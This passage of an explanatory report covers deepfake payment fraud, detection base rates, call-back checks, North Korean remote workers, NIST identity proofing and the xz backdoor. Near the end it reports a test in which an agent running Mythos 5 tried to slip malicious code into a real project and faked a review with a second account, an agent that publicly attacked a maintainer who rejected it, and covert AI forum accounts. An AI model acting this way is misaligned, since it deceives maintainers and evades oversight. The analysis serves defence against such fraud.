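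Brinsa concludes that the deception worked on the targeted employee at both banks, but that in New York someone in the back office could still hold the money. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in. It may have had a rule about new payees, or someone may have thought the transfer looked odd. Prosecutors also haven't described the controls at the Rhode Island bank, which may have had a second check that failed. Two cases are too few to show how much a back office helps in general.

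The back office in New York shows how a second check can be independent in practice. As far as anyone has reported, its staff took no part in the calls, so they never heard the chief executive's cloned voice or the lawyer's explanations and could not be deceived by them. If an employee's manager had been brought onto the same call to listen, the manager would have formally counted as a second approver but would have been deceived too.

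| Case | Who seemed to confirm the order | How the confirmation arrived | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Several colleagues | On the fraudsters' own video call | HK$200 million sent in 15 transfers |
| Fideuram, 2026 | A law firm partner | The false lawyer rang the chairman | €95 million sent, about €53 million recovered |
| New York bank, 2024 (alleged) | An outside lawyer | The fraudsters' email named the lawyer to call | Back office stopped about $2.85 million |
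| Rhode Island bank, 2024 (alleged) | An outside lawyer | By the same routine, according to prosecutors | About $2.7 million lost |

### Whether people can tell

Listening more carefully would probably not have saved the victims. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) played people 80 voices, half of them human, and asked which were AI. The listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices to be human, and only 62% of the real ones.

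They caught 42% of the clones and raised false alarms about 38% of the real people. A verdict of "AI" was only about 1.1 times as likely for a clone as for a real voice (0.42 ÷ 0.38), which makes it almost useless as a warning. If an employee believes that one in 100 calls like this one is fake, and the voice then sounds artificial, the estimate should rise only to about 1.1 in 100.

An employee on the phone usually has to judge whether the caller is the same person they spoke to before. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person had spoken both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the voices to be the same person's about 80% of the time. When asked instead whether a voice was AI-generated, they recognised the AI voices about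 60% of the time.

These listeners were judging strangers. An assistant who speaks to the chief executive every morning might do better, and companies could reasonably give that assistant's doubts more weight. But the victims of these frauds had little chance to use that kind of familiarity. Arup's employee worked on a different continent from the executive he thought he was watching, and an outside lawyer is normally a stranger.

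Fake faces are no easier to spot. Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 664 people on still pictures. Participants of ordinary ability recognised only 31% of the AI-generated faces as fake, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, recognised 41%. Random guessing would have caught about 50%. Five minutes of training in common flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised the figures to 51% and 64%. Even with training, people of ordinary ability still missed about half the fakes, and the makers of image generators keep removing the flaws that the training teaches.

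The best overall figures on how well people detect fake video come from Diel and colleagues (2024). In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, they pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found average accuracy of 57% for video and 62% for audio, where guessing gives 50%. The results varied so much between experiments that neither average was reliably better than guessing. Many of the experiments used fakes made with older software, so people today may do worse.

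The Hong Kong police recommend asking the other person to turn their head while the employee watches for glitches, or to answer questions that test who they are. Either check would have worked against the recording used against Arup. Both are weaker against software that puts a false face on a live person, who can turn and talk normally. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in another case kept a departed employee on a company's payroll for years and collected the salary. When the human resources department asked for a video call with this employee, an impostor allegedly used an AI program to appear with the employee's face. Fake job applicants have used similar tools in interviews. A question that only the real person can answer remains useful, provided the answer isn't on the internet or in an email account that the impostor can read.

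### Whether software can tell

Detection programs look for traces that a generator leaves in sound or pictures, many of which people cannot perceive. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a group of forensic experts who analyse suspected deepfakes for journalists and fact-checkers. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on the group's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and gives the example of a deepfake video of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who spoke straight to the camera with clear audio and no background noise. Detection programs can be very accurate in such conditions, but these are rare in practice.

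Most of the recordings the group received were of worse quality. Messaging apps and social media compress recordings, which can remove the traces that detection programs need. Loud music hid the evidence in a recording that supposedly featured Georgia's president, and overlapping voices did the same in a purported phone call with an Indian politician. Programs gave inconclusive results for a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because radio speech differs from the speech in their training data. Programs can also give one wrong result for a whole recording that mixes real and fake voices.

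A business call has several of these problems at once. The sound and picture are compressed, people talk over each other, and in a group meeting some participants may be genuine. The programs that anlen and Wojciak discuss also analyzed a saved file, with no need for an immediate result, whereas an employee needs an answer before the meeting ends, or at least before the payment goes out.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well deepfake detectors work outside the laboratory. The test material included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fakes from genuine material, the leading open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, and so did open-source ones after further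 training on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Developers of both detectors and voice and video generators have had time to improve their tools since then.

A narrower kind of detector, which compares a recording with verified samples of one particular person, may help somewhat. A company could collect samples from the dozen executives who can order large transfers, but it could hardly do so for every partner at the world's 50 largest law firms.

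Software and people can also complement each other. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), a study with 15,016 participants, Groh and colleagues found that ordinary people and the leading detection program of the time were about equally accurate on video but made different kinds of mistakes. That difference makes a second check valuable. People who could see the program's prediction were more accurate than people or the program alone, although its wrong predictions often made their answers worse. A sensible design would ask employees for their own judgement before showing them the program's, for the same reason that the second officer checking a face match should not see the first officer's verdict.

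### How rare fakes swamp the detector

Even a much better detector would run into a problem of numbers. Let r be the share of calls that are fake, h the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine calls that set it off by mistake. The chance that a call is fake, given an alarm, is

P = rh / [rh + (1 − r)f]

Suppose a large company screens 100,000 calls a year and 10 of them are fake (r = 0.0001). Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine calls, which is optimistic for compressed audio. It will catch nine fakes and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 genuine calls. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 flagged calls are fake, so P is about 0.9%.

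Staff who have investigated a hundred alarms without finding a fraud will probably stop taking them seriously. The detector would then fail because staff ignored its alarms, even though its accuracy had not changed.

The remedy is to screen fewer calls. If the company runs the detector only when a caller wants money sent to a new account, and one in 100 of these calls is fake, the detector becomes far more useful.

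| Genuine calls wrongly flagged | Chance that an alarm is real, if 1 call in 10,000 is fake | Chance that an alarm is real, if 1 call in 100 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% |

(The detector catches 90% of fakes in every row.)

But a request to pay a new account justifies a check even without an alarm. The detector adds little if the company checks all such requests in some other way, and a company that checks only those that set off an alarm will miss one fake in 10. Detection software is more useful for deciding which calls to investigate first than for approving payments.

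People can also dismiss real recordings as fake. A speaker in Ghana called a real video of himself a deepfake, and WITNESS's experts found it hard to show that nobody had altered it. An executive who regretted a genuine order could likewise claim it was faked, so a company needs to record who confirmed a payment without relying on how anyone sounded.

### Calling back on a number already on file

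The older and better method doesn't rely on the voice. The employee hangs up and calls the executive on a number from a directory that existed before the request arrived. Brinsa suggests calling the chief executive on a number the company already has. The Hong Kong police advise people to verify by phone when a friend or relative asks for money in a recording.

Calling the executive back works because the fraudsters control what they send but usually not where the employee's call goes. Even a perfect clone of the executive's voice doesn't help them if the real executive answers and has never heard of the deal. They would have to take over the executive's phone line or alter the company's directory in advance, and both are harder than cloning a voice. Unlike listening for glitches, call-back doesn't get weaker as voice cloning improves.

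The phone number used for verification has to come from a source the fraudsters could not have tampered with. In the alleged New York scheme, employees called lawyers named in the emails. To verify them independently, the employees would have needed to find the law firm's switchboard number on an old invoice or in a professional directory, then ask the switchboard for the named lawyer. An incoming call does not verify the caller, even if the right name appears on the screen, because callers can falsify the displayed number.

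Call-back can still fail in several ways:

- *The number on file is wrong.* A fraudster may have asked the company to "update" it a month earlier. Changes to contact details need the same check as payments, made through the old details.
- *Somebody else answers.* A thief who has persuaded a phone company to transfer a number receives the call. Help desks that reset passwords for convincing callers create a similar weakness.
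- *The person who answers has been deceived.* Fideuram's chairman would have confirmed the transfers in good faith.
- *The person who answers is dishonest.* An executive who is stealing from the company will confirm the theft.
- *The question is too vague.* "Did you ask for a payment?" may get a truthful yes when a fraudster has changed only the account number on a genuine invoice. The caller should read out the amount, the recipient and the account.
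- *Nobody makes the call.* This is probably the most common failure, and the script in the New York indictment seems designed to cause it.

Some illustrative numbers show how much the missed calls matter. Let p be the chance that a fraudster convinces the employee, c the share of convinced employees who still make the call, and q the chance that the fraudster can defeat a call once made. The fraud succeeds with probability

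p × [(1 − c) + cq]

With p = 0.1, c = 0.8 and q = 0.01, the risk is 2.1%. A perfectly secure phone line (q = 0) would lower it only to 2.0%, but having every employee make the call (c = 1) would lower it to 0.1%, even without a more secure line.

An employee who believes the chief executive wants speed and secrecy will tend to make an exception, so the company shouldn't leave the decision to that employee. The payment system can block transfers to a new account until someone who was not on the original call has confirmed the details with the person who supposedly requested the payment. Brinsa adds that this person should confirm the receiving account using information that the callers did not supply. The company should support an employee who delays the transfer for these checks, "even if the caller really is the boss". Executives can make this easier by telling staff in advance that they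 expect to be called back, and by thanking the first clerk who interrupts a real deal to call them.

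## North Korean workers hired under false identities

Calling an executive back works because the company's directory lists the real executive's number, but when the company has hired an impostor, the number on file is the impostor's own. North Korea has thousands of state-controlled IT workers who take remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities. Its government receives an estimated 85–90% of the proceeds, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The US Treasury put the schemes' revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

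### Worker, lender and host

The employer sees one new employee, but several people are usually involved. The worker does the job from North Korea, China, Russia or elsewhere. An identity lender may supply a name and documents, and sometimes appears in person. In other cases, a broker has stolen the identity and its owner doesn't know about the job. A host in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it connected at home, so the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to log in from the United States. Investigators call a home with many of these laptops a "laptop farm".

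The Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three Americans convicted in Georgia who both lent their identities to overseas workers and hosted computers for them. Alexander Travis (then a serving soldier), Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay let the workers apply for jobs in their names and helped them pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. Travis and Salazar took drug tests themselves, so the testers examined real Americans who were never going to do the jobs. The workers rented these identities cheaply, since the three men received at least $59,000, or about 5% of the roughly $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries.

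A Massachusetts court sentenced Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang in 2026 for their part in a larger scheme that used stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies and brought North Korea over $5 million. Kejia Wang supervised at least five hosts, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Someone overseas also used one of these computers to take export-controlled data from a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

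In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas, including those of the three men in Georgia. The five defendants' schemes affected more than 136 companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million. One defendant, the Ukrainian broker Oleksandr Didenko, sold stolen identities that workers used at 40 companies. Together with the Wang case, these prosecutions cover about $7 million over several years, less than 1% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone.

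Dividing the work this way also lets one worker hold several jobs. Christina Chapman, an American host sentenced in July 2025, labelled each laptop with the matching employer and stolen identity (Fortune, 2025). Some workers now pass their assignments to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary, according to the FBI. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the FBI issued with other governments, warns that a team may also share one account, so the person a manager deals with may change with the time of day.

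### KnowBe4's new engineer

KnowBe4, a company that trains employees to recognise online fraud, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. Sjouwerman (2024) gave the company's account in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. Staff interviewed the applicant on video four times and confirmed that the face matched the photograph on the application. The background check came back clear.

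Both results were accurate. But the applicant had supplied the photograph, a stock picture altered with AI, so the match showed only that two things the applicant had presented were consistent. The background check covered the American whose identity the applicant was using. Nobody seems to have verified that the person on the screen was this American, which is the last step in NIST's identity proofing process.

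The new laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. Security software raised the alarm at 9:55 pm on 15 July. The engineer blamed a problem with a router, said a phone call was impossible and later stopped replying. By about 10:20 pm KnowBe4 had isolated the laptop. The company lost no data. Its new employees start without access to the systems that run its products.

The malware exposed the worker after every identity check had failed to. An impostor who only wrote good code might have stayed for years and ended up approving other people's changes. Many do submit good code, though they may not write it themselves. The security company Huntress, quoted in The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026), found that these workers often do the legitimate work they were hired to do.

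### How the workers use AI

A chatbot may do much of these workers' work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, complete coding tests and then do the job. Anthropic concluded, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, that the operatives did not appear able to write code or communicate professionally without Claude. That inability is hard to establish from chatbot use, since a capable programmer who delegated everything would look much the same. Either way, fluent English and working code are now poor evidence of who an employee is.

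Other companies have found AI being used at earlier stages. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) lists its use for mock interviews, translation, and testing whether an application would get past automated screening. Virtualization Review (2025) reports that OpenAI found people generating résumés and references with automated scripts and asking ChatGPT for answers during live interviews. OpenAI (2025) could not determine the users' nationalities, but their behaviour was consistent with the North Korean schemes.

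The security company CrowdStrike thought it very likely that workers also used live deepfakes in video interviews. Fortune (2025) reported that this could let one person interview for the same job several times with different faces. Biometric Update reported that ESET, another security company, found workers replacing their own faces in live video with those of the people they were impersonating.

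AI also makes it practical to apply for thousands of jobs. *Experts uncover another massive North Korean fake IT worker scam network* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a group of 22 operators that the security company Nisos studied. They sent more than 166,000 applications, attended more than 21,000 interviews and received 76 offers. Only about one interview in 280 led to an offer, but the group still averaged more than three offers per operator.

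### When the impostor becomes an approver

An impostor who gets through hiring receives genuine credentials, so later login checks will not expose the false identity. Two such hires endanger an approval rule more than one does. In February 2026 an Australian company raised suspicions about three employees at one healthcare business, and Huntress concluded that all three were probably North Koreans posing as Chinese nationals. Two of them had submitted identity card photographs that showed the same damage on the back because it was the same card, according to IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026). Activity on the accounts peaked at nine in the morning, Pyongyang time. Nobody could have noticed the repeated damage from either photograph alone, so employers should compare new documents with those they already hold.

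The reports do not mention any of the three approving another's work. But if they had been reviewers at a software company, one could have written a change and another approved it. They might be three distinct people and still not be independent, since they would answer to the same government. For the earlier formula k − m + 1, it makes little difference whether one person or one organisation controls the m accounts.

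The damage depends partly on who picks the reviewer. If the author of a change can choose, they can always pick a colleague from the same scheme. On a ten-person team that includes the author and two accomplices, software that picks a reviewer at random from the other nine members will choose an accomplice 22% of the time (2 ÷ 9). In a pool of 200 reviewers the figure falls to 1%, although most of them may not know the code well enough to review it. Random assignment costs little and works even when the company doesn't know it has hired an impostor, but a patient group can keep submitting changes until an accomplice is assigned.

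### What NIST asks for

NIST's identity proofing guidelines, SP 800-63A-4 (2025), offer a more direct remedy. NIST wrote them mainly for government online services, but a private employer can apply the same checks to its approvers. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out three levels of identity assurance and grades documents as "fair", "strong" or "superior". Software can verify "superior" documents through a digital signature.

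| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with an agent in the room or on video at a supervised kiosk |
| Documents | One, graded fair or better | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | As at level 2 |
| Link to the applicant | Face comparison, a code sent to a validated address, or access to a linked account | Similar methods, with stricter rules for stronger documents | Comparison of the face or another biometric |
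| Biometric sample kept | Not required | Not required | Required |

KnowBe4's interviews would not have met even level 1, because the interviewers compared the applicant's face with a picture from the application, not one from a validated document. At every level, the provider must also check the applicant's details against a reliable source and send a notice to a validated address explaining how to dispute the enrolment. A victim of identity theft could learn about the fraud from this notice, but someone paid to lend their identity would ignore it.

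### Live faces and injected video

When an applicant enrols remotely with a face scan, the provider must confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. A *liveness check*, which NIST calls presentation attack detection, looks for signs of a photograph, a screen or a mask. NIST requires the software to accept fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts.

In an *injection attack*, the false video enters the system between the camera and the software that examines the face. Comparing the face with the document then gives no protection, because the forger has made the two match. In August 2026, Huntress found equipment at a financial firm that could be used this way. An employee's computer had a device for remote control and, days later, another that could feed video into Zoom as if it came from a webcam, according to The Hacker News.

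NIST's defences include looking for software that imitates a camera, analysing the video for signs of forgery, and encrypting the connection. If a trained agent watches the session, they must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of their face, though better deepfake software may eventually handle these. Verifying that the video comes from a genuine camera should remain effective for longer, because it does not rely on anyone noticing a flaw in the picture. NIST recommends this check but does not require it, and acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture cannot stop every injection attack.

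Under the other limits, face-matching software may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 pairs of different people and reject at most one in 100 genuine applicants. Software that inspects documents may accept up to 10% of forgeries and reject up to 10% of genuine documents. Software that meets these limits in tests could do worse against a determined forger. NIST requires providers to publish their biometric and document test results, so an employer can ask for the measured rates before choosing a provider.

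The document check is the weak point, because an impostor whose forged card shows their own face will pass the face comparison. The face-matching limit of one in 10,000 is irrelevant in that case. If document software caught only 90% of forgeries, someone who applied to ten companies could expect to get past it once. Recorded Future, a security company, observed one group applying to more than 1,100 companies, according to The Hacker News. Checking the digital signature on a passport chip is much safer than judging a photograph of the passport, because a forger who changes the portrait cannot produce a valid signature for it.

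### What an on-site visit adds

NIST requires applicants to come to a controlled site only at level 3. At that level, the provider must also hand over or enrol the first login device in person. If this happens on a different day from the identity check, the provider compares the person's biometric with the sample it took earlier. These rules would prevent a company from posting a security key to a laptop farm.

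An in-person visit makes injected video much harder to use, but someone who has lent their identity can still attend. The Georgia defendants had genuine documents and their own faces, so even error-free software would have accepted them. The governments' joint alert recommends in-person interviews but also warns that North Korean workers use stand-ins for in-person contact, so a single visit may confirm only the stand-in's identity.

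The company needs to check that the person who visits is the person who does the work. Before letting an employee approve changes, it could invite them to the office, compare their biometrics with the stored sample, and ask them to explain several decisions from their recent work. The people in Georgia who lent their identities would probably have failed that last test. Repeating the check at short notice would make it harder for the worker to coach a lender.

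The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means continuing to check workers' identities throughout their employment and looking for combinations of warning signs. A single sign, such as remote-control software or frequent changes of bank account, may have an innocent explanation.

### Cost, exclusion and privacy

Bringing every remote employee to an office would be expensive and might defeat the purpose of hiring remotely. But a company with 5,000 employees may have only 20 who can approve large payments or changes to its most important code. It can reserve level 3 for them and, as KnowBe4 did, give everyone else restricted access at first.

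Stricter checks also turn away honest people. At the highest error rates NIST allows, software that checks identity documents could reject 100 of every 1,000 genuine applicants, and face matching could reject another nine of the remaining 900. NIST allows results for any demographic group to be up to 25% worse than for the whole population, so some unequal treatment can remain. The FBI warns that aggressive measures against North Korean workers carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees, and that blocking applicants whose names are on a list can hurt the people whose identities the workers stole.

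To help applicants without the usual documents, including disabled and homeless people, NIST mainly suggests using a "trusted referee", a person trained to assist them. It also suggests letting someone who knows the applicant vouch for them. These options help at levels 1 and 2, but NIST does not offer the referee as a substitute for level 3's requirements. An employer that insists on level 3 should be ready to pay for replacement documents or give an employee who can't meet it equally good work without approval rights.

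The privacy objection is also strongest at level 3, because the provider must keep a biometric sample. If that sample is stolen, the employee can't change it like a password. NIST requires informed consent, a published retention period and a deletion process, and level 2 has an option without automated biometric matching. But employees are less free to refuse consent when their job depends on it. Employers can reduce the harm by storing samples only for people with approval rights and deleting them when those rights end.

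## The xz software project: accounts that appear to share one operator

An employer can ask an approver to bring a passport to the office, but volunteers who write free software together over the internet often know one another only by account name. XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools, is one such project. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of the Linux operating system use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Yet for years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, was its *maintainer*, the person who decides which changes to accept and publishes new versions.

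In February 2024 a second maintainer, known only as Jia Tan, published a version of xz containing a *backdoor*. This hidden code would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Several little-known accounts had helped Jia Tan, and one person or group may have run them all.

### How Jia Tan gained control

Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless change in October 2021, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan sent more, and Collin began accepting them in February 2022. In April an account named Jigar Kumar started complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin had not yet accepted one of Jia Tan's changes, although he had already accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related project. Collin apologised for being slow and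 mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested Collin hand the project to somebody else. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

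By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, while *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates it to December 2022. Jia Tan also took over much of the routine work and contributed more documentation and translation than code. Such work builds a reputation without attracting much scrutiny.

In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day. In March, after nine months of silence, Jansen asked Debian to adopt the latest version, and two more unknown accounts supported the request within about a day. Debian adopted it on 27 March.

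A day later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins were using so much processing power. The backdoor had reached only test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of nobody who exploited it.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The emails and code changes are public, and Collin (username Larhzu) has confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed both releases that contained the backdoor. There is no comparable proof that Jia Tan's operator also ran the Kumar, Ens or Jansen accounts. If the same operator did run them, they were *sock puppets*, extra accounts that one party uses to pose as other people.

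The circumstantial evidence is considerable. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* notes that the addresses had a similar format and that Jia Tan, Kumar and Ens made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. Researchers still word the conclusion cautiously. Cox thinks it "likely" that the accounts were fakes, and *Closing the Chain* (2025) calls Kumar and Ens "suspected" sock puppets.

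Przymus and Durieux searched more systematically, examining 1,020 code changes, 2,944 events on GitHub (the website that hosted the project) and 307 mailing list messages. Eight newcomers appeared on the mailing list while Jia Tan was gaining trust, and six of them were active only in that period. The researchers found no direct links between the accounts, and some of the six may have been ordinary users with one question.

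Securelist considers that either a team or one person may have run the accounts. It also suggests that a team recruited or manipulated a genuine Jia Tan in early 2024, in which case Kumar and Ens may have been real users who happened to complain. Such late recruitment fits poorly with Jansen's activity, since he supplied a useful component in mid-2023 and returned to promote the result. The XZ Utils project now blames Jia Tan and "the team behind him" in its authors list.

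If one party ran the accounts, the requests for a new maintainer all came from one source, though to Collin they appeared to come from several independent people. It is less clear how much the pressure influenced him, because he had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest emails arrived.

### Code review compares account names

*Code review* is a form of multi-party approval in which one programmer writes a change and another reads and approves it before it becomes part of the software. The Intercept (2024) reported that XZ Utils did not require code review for its maintainers' changes, so Jia Tan could add code without anyone else's approval. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted 24 sets of changes that Jia Tan had merged with no review by anyone else.

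A project that does require review usually relies on software to reject an approval from the author, and the software typically does so by comparing account names. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, state the rule formally. Their system manages documents that AI agents may rely on, such as a company's purchasing policy. When an organisation turns on the system's "governed" mode, a version v with author α(v) can go from draft to published only if

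approver ≠ α(v)

Even a reviewer with full rights cannot approve their own work. The system enforces this where it changes a document's status, not in the app on the user's screen, so a modified app cannot skip the check.

But the system typically identifies reviewers by email address. If one person holds two registered addresses, the two sides of the formula differ and the system accepts the approval. Its tamper-evident history would then record that person as two reviewers. Sulpovar and colleagues leave impersonation to future work, and leave reviewers who approve false information to other safeguards. That is reasonable for a document system, but an organisation that adopts it still has to find out who owns the addresses.

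Jansen's speed improvement to XZ Utils might have passed a check that its author and approver had different names. Jansen wrote it, and Jia Tan welcomed it warmly and merged the final part. If one party ran both accounts, the author and approver had the same interests despite their different names. Collin, a real third person, also reworked the code, but on its own the change could pass for an innocent improvement.

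An honest reviewer might have missed the backdoor too. Jia Tan hid most of it in test files that people cannot read as ordinary code. The part that activated it was in the package that users downloaded but not in the code on GitHub, so a reviewer could have approved everything on GitHub without seeing that part.

### How cheap a persona has become

Whoever operated Jia Tan kept up the persona for about two and a half years. AI can now do much of that work. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people exchanged text messages with a human and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 of these games in total. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and in 36% without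 that persona. Guessing would have given 50%.

Five minutes of chat is much easier to fake than two years of shared work, but many software contributions involve less conversation than the eight messages of a typical game. People can also improve with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school students became better at spotting AI players in a live group game, even as the impostors became more convincing. But those students were playing a game about impostors, and a maintainer who receives a useful bug fix has no particular reason to look for one.

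AI-run accounts are already contributing to real projects. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes "Kai Gritun", an account created on 1 February 2026 that proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Major projects accepted several of them. Jia Tan, by comparison, wrote a little over 500 changes in about two years. Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* notes that Gritun's GitHub profile did not disclose that it belonged to an AI. But the agent told one maintainer by email that it was an AI, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), so this was not a determined attempt to pass as human.

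Another agent was easy to recognise, partly from emoji that an operator who wanted to hide would have left out. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected the agent's contribution that same month, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) thought the contribution was clearly AI-generated, and noticed that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji associated with the agent software OpenClaw.

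A closer parallel to XZ Utils came in August 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its tests of AI hacking ability. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project. It packaged the code with a working bug fix and used a second account to claim that a user had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and given it open internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions online in 10 of 122 test runs, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

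Like Kumar and Ens, the second account could only influence the person with the power to approve changes. The attempt failed because the maintainer rejected the change after a bystander read it and warned publicly that it was malicious, which counting supporters would not have revealed.

Online communities can be slower to react. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers ran covert AI accounts in a discussion forum. The accounts claimed professional expertise and personal trauma to win arguments. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended.

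### Timing and writing style

Every change to XZ Utils records a time and a time zone, and people searched these records for clues about Jia Tan. In April 2024 the programmer Alejandro Colomar posted *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024). He suspected that a few changes with unusual time zones were made during Jia Tan's visits to an intelligence agency. Joey Hess, writing as joeyh (2024) in the same discussion, replied that the maintainer, Collin, had applied many of those changes, so the time zone was probably Collin's. Two days after his first message, Colomar acknowledged a mistake in his analysis of the timestamps.

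Jia Tan also made the malicious changes outside the account's usual hours. Securelist suggested that someone else had used the account, that a team was sharing it, or that Jia Tan was in a hurry. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Timing will become even less useful as evidence as AI agents take over the work, because an operator can run an agent at any hour.

Similar mistakes in the emails are weak evidence too, since unrelated people who learned English as a second language can make the same ones. An operator can now ask a model to write differently for each account. The jump from 36% to 73% in Jones and Bergen's experiment shows how much a model's instructions can change the impression it makes.

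AI-written work doesn't show that an account is fake either. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) cites estimates that close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, use AI coding agents, so even a perfect detector of AI-written code would flag many honest programmers.

### Contribution records and networks

Nealon measured how well contribution records could have exposed Jia Tan, using data from XZ Utils and 19 comparable projects. In one test, Nealon looked for people who had merged their own changes without review soon after joining. Of 1,996 people who had proposed changes, 40 had merged their own without review. Excluding longer-standing contributors left Jia Tan and three people whose merges had ordinary explanations. One of the three had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person.

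The detector wrongly flagged three of 1,995 other people, a rate of only 0.15%. But infiltrators are rare, like fake calls, so false alarms would far outnumber real detections here too. Among a million contributors, the same rate would put about 1,500 innocent people under suspicion.

Another test looked for people who had written an unusually large share of a project's code in a short time. It also flagged Jia Tan and three others. Only Jia Tan and the person who had met the previous maintainer failed both tests, so flagging only people who failed both would cut the false alarms from three to one. But Nealon built the tests around Jia Tan's known behaviour, so the results don't show how many other infiltrators they would catch. The tests also examine one account at a time, and Kumar and Ens sent emails but no code, so the tests could not have linked them to Jia Tan.

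False accusations harm innocent people. When the backdoor became public, GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's, and did not restore it until 2 April. Nealon warns that many honest contributors use aliases or have little presence online, and recommends investigating without assuming bad intent.

Detectors that use the social graph might have flagged Kumar and Ens because they had few links to anyone else. Jia Tan, who worked closely with Collin and contributed to several other projects, would have been harder to detect. AI may weaken this approach even against less patient operators. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, built AI-run social media accounts that imitated the structure of human social networks, and found that both text-based and network-based detectors performed substantially worse.

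*AgentRob* (2026) cites earlier research on social media in which AI-driven accounts reduced detectors' performance by 30%, though detectors built from specially trained language models could outperform older methods. In a software project, a fake account looks well connected only after real maintainers accept its work. That used to take patience, but the Kai Gritun account did it in two weeks.

### What changed after the backdoor

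Collin reviewed almost three years of Jia Tan's contributions and confirmed eight malicious changes. He published clean releases on 29 May 2024. A long-standing contributor to XZ Utils and to Gentoo, a version of Linux, became the second main maintainer. Collin also moved the project's website back to an address only he controls.

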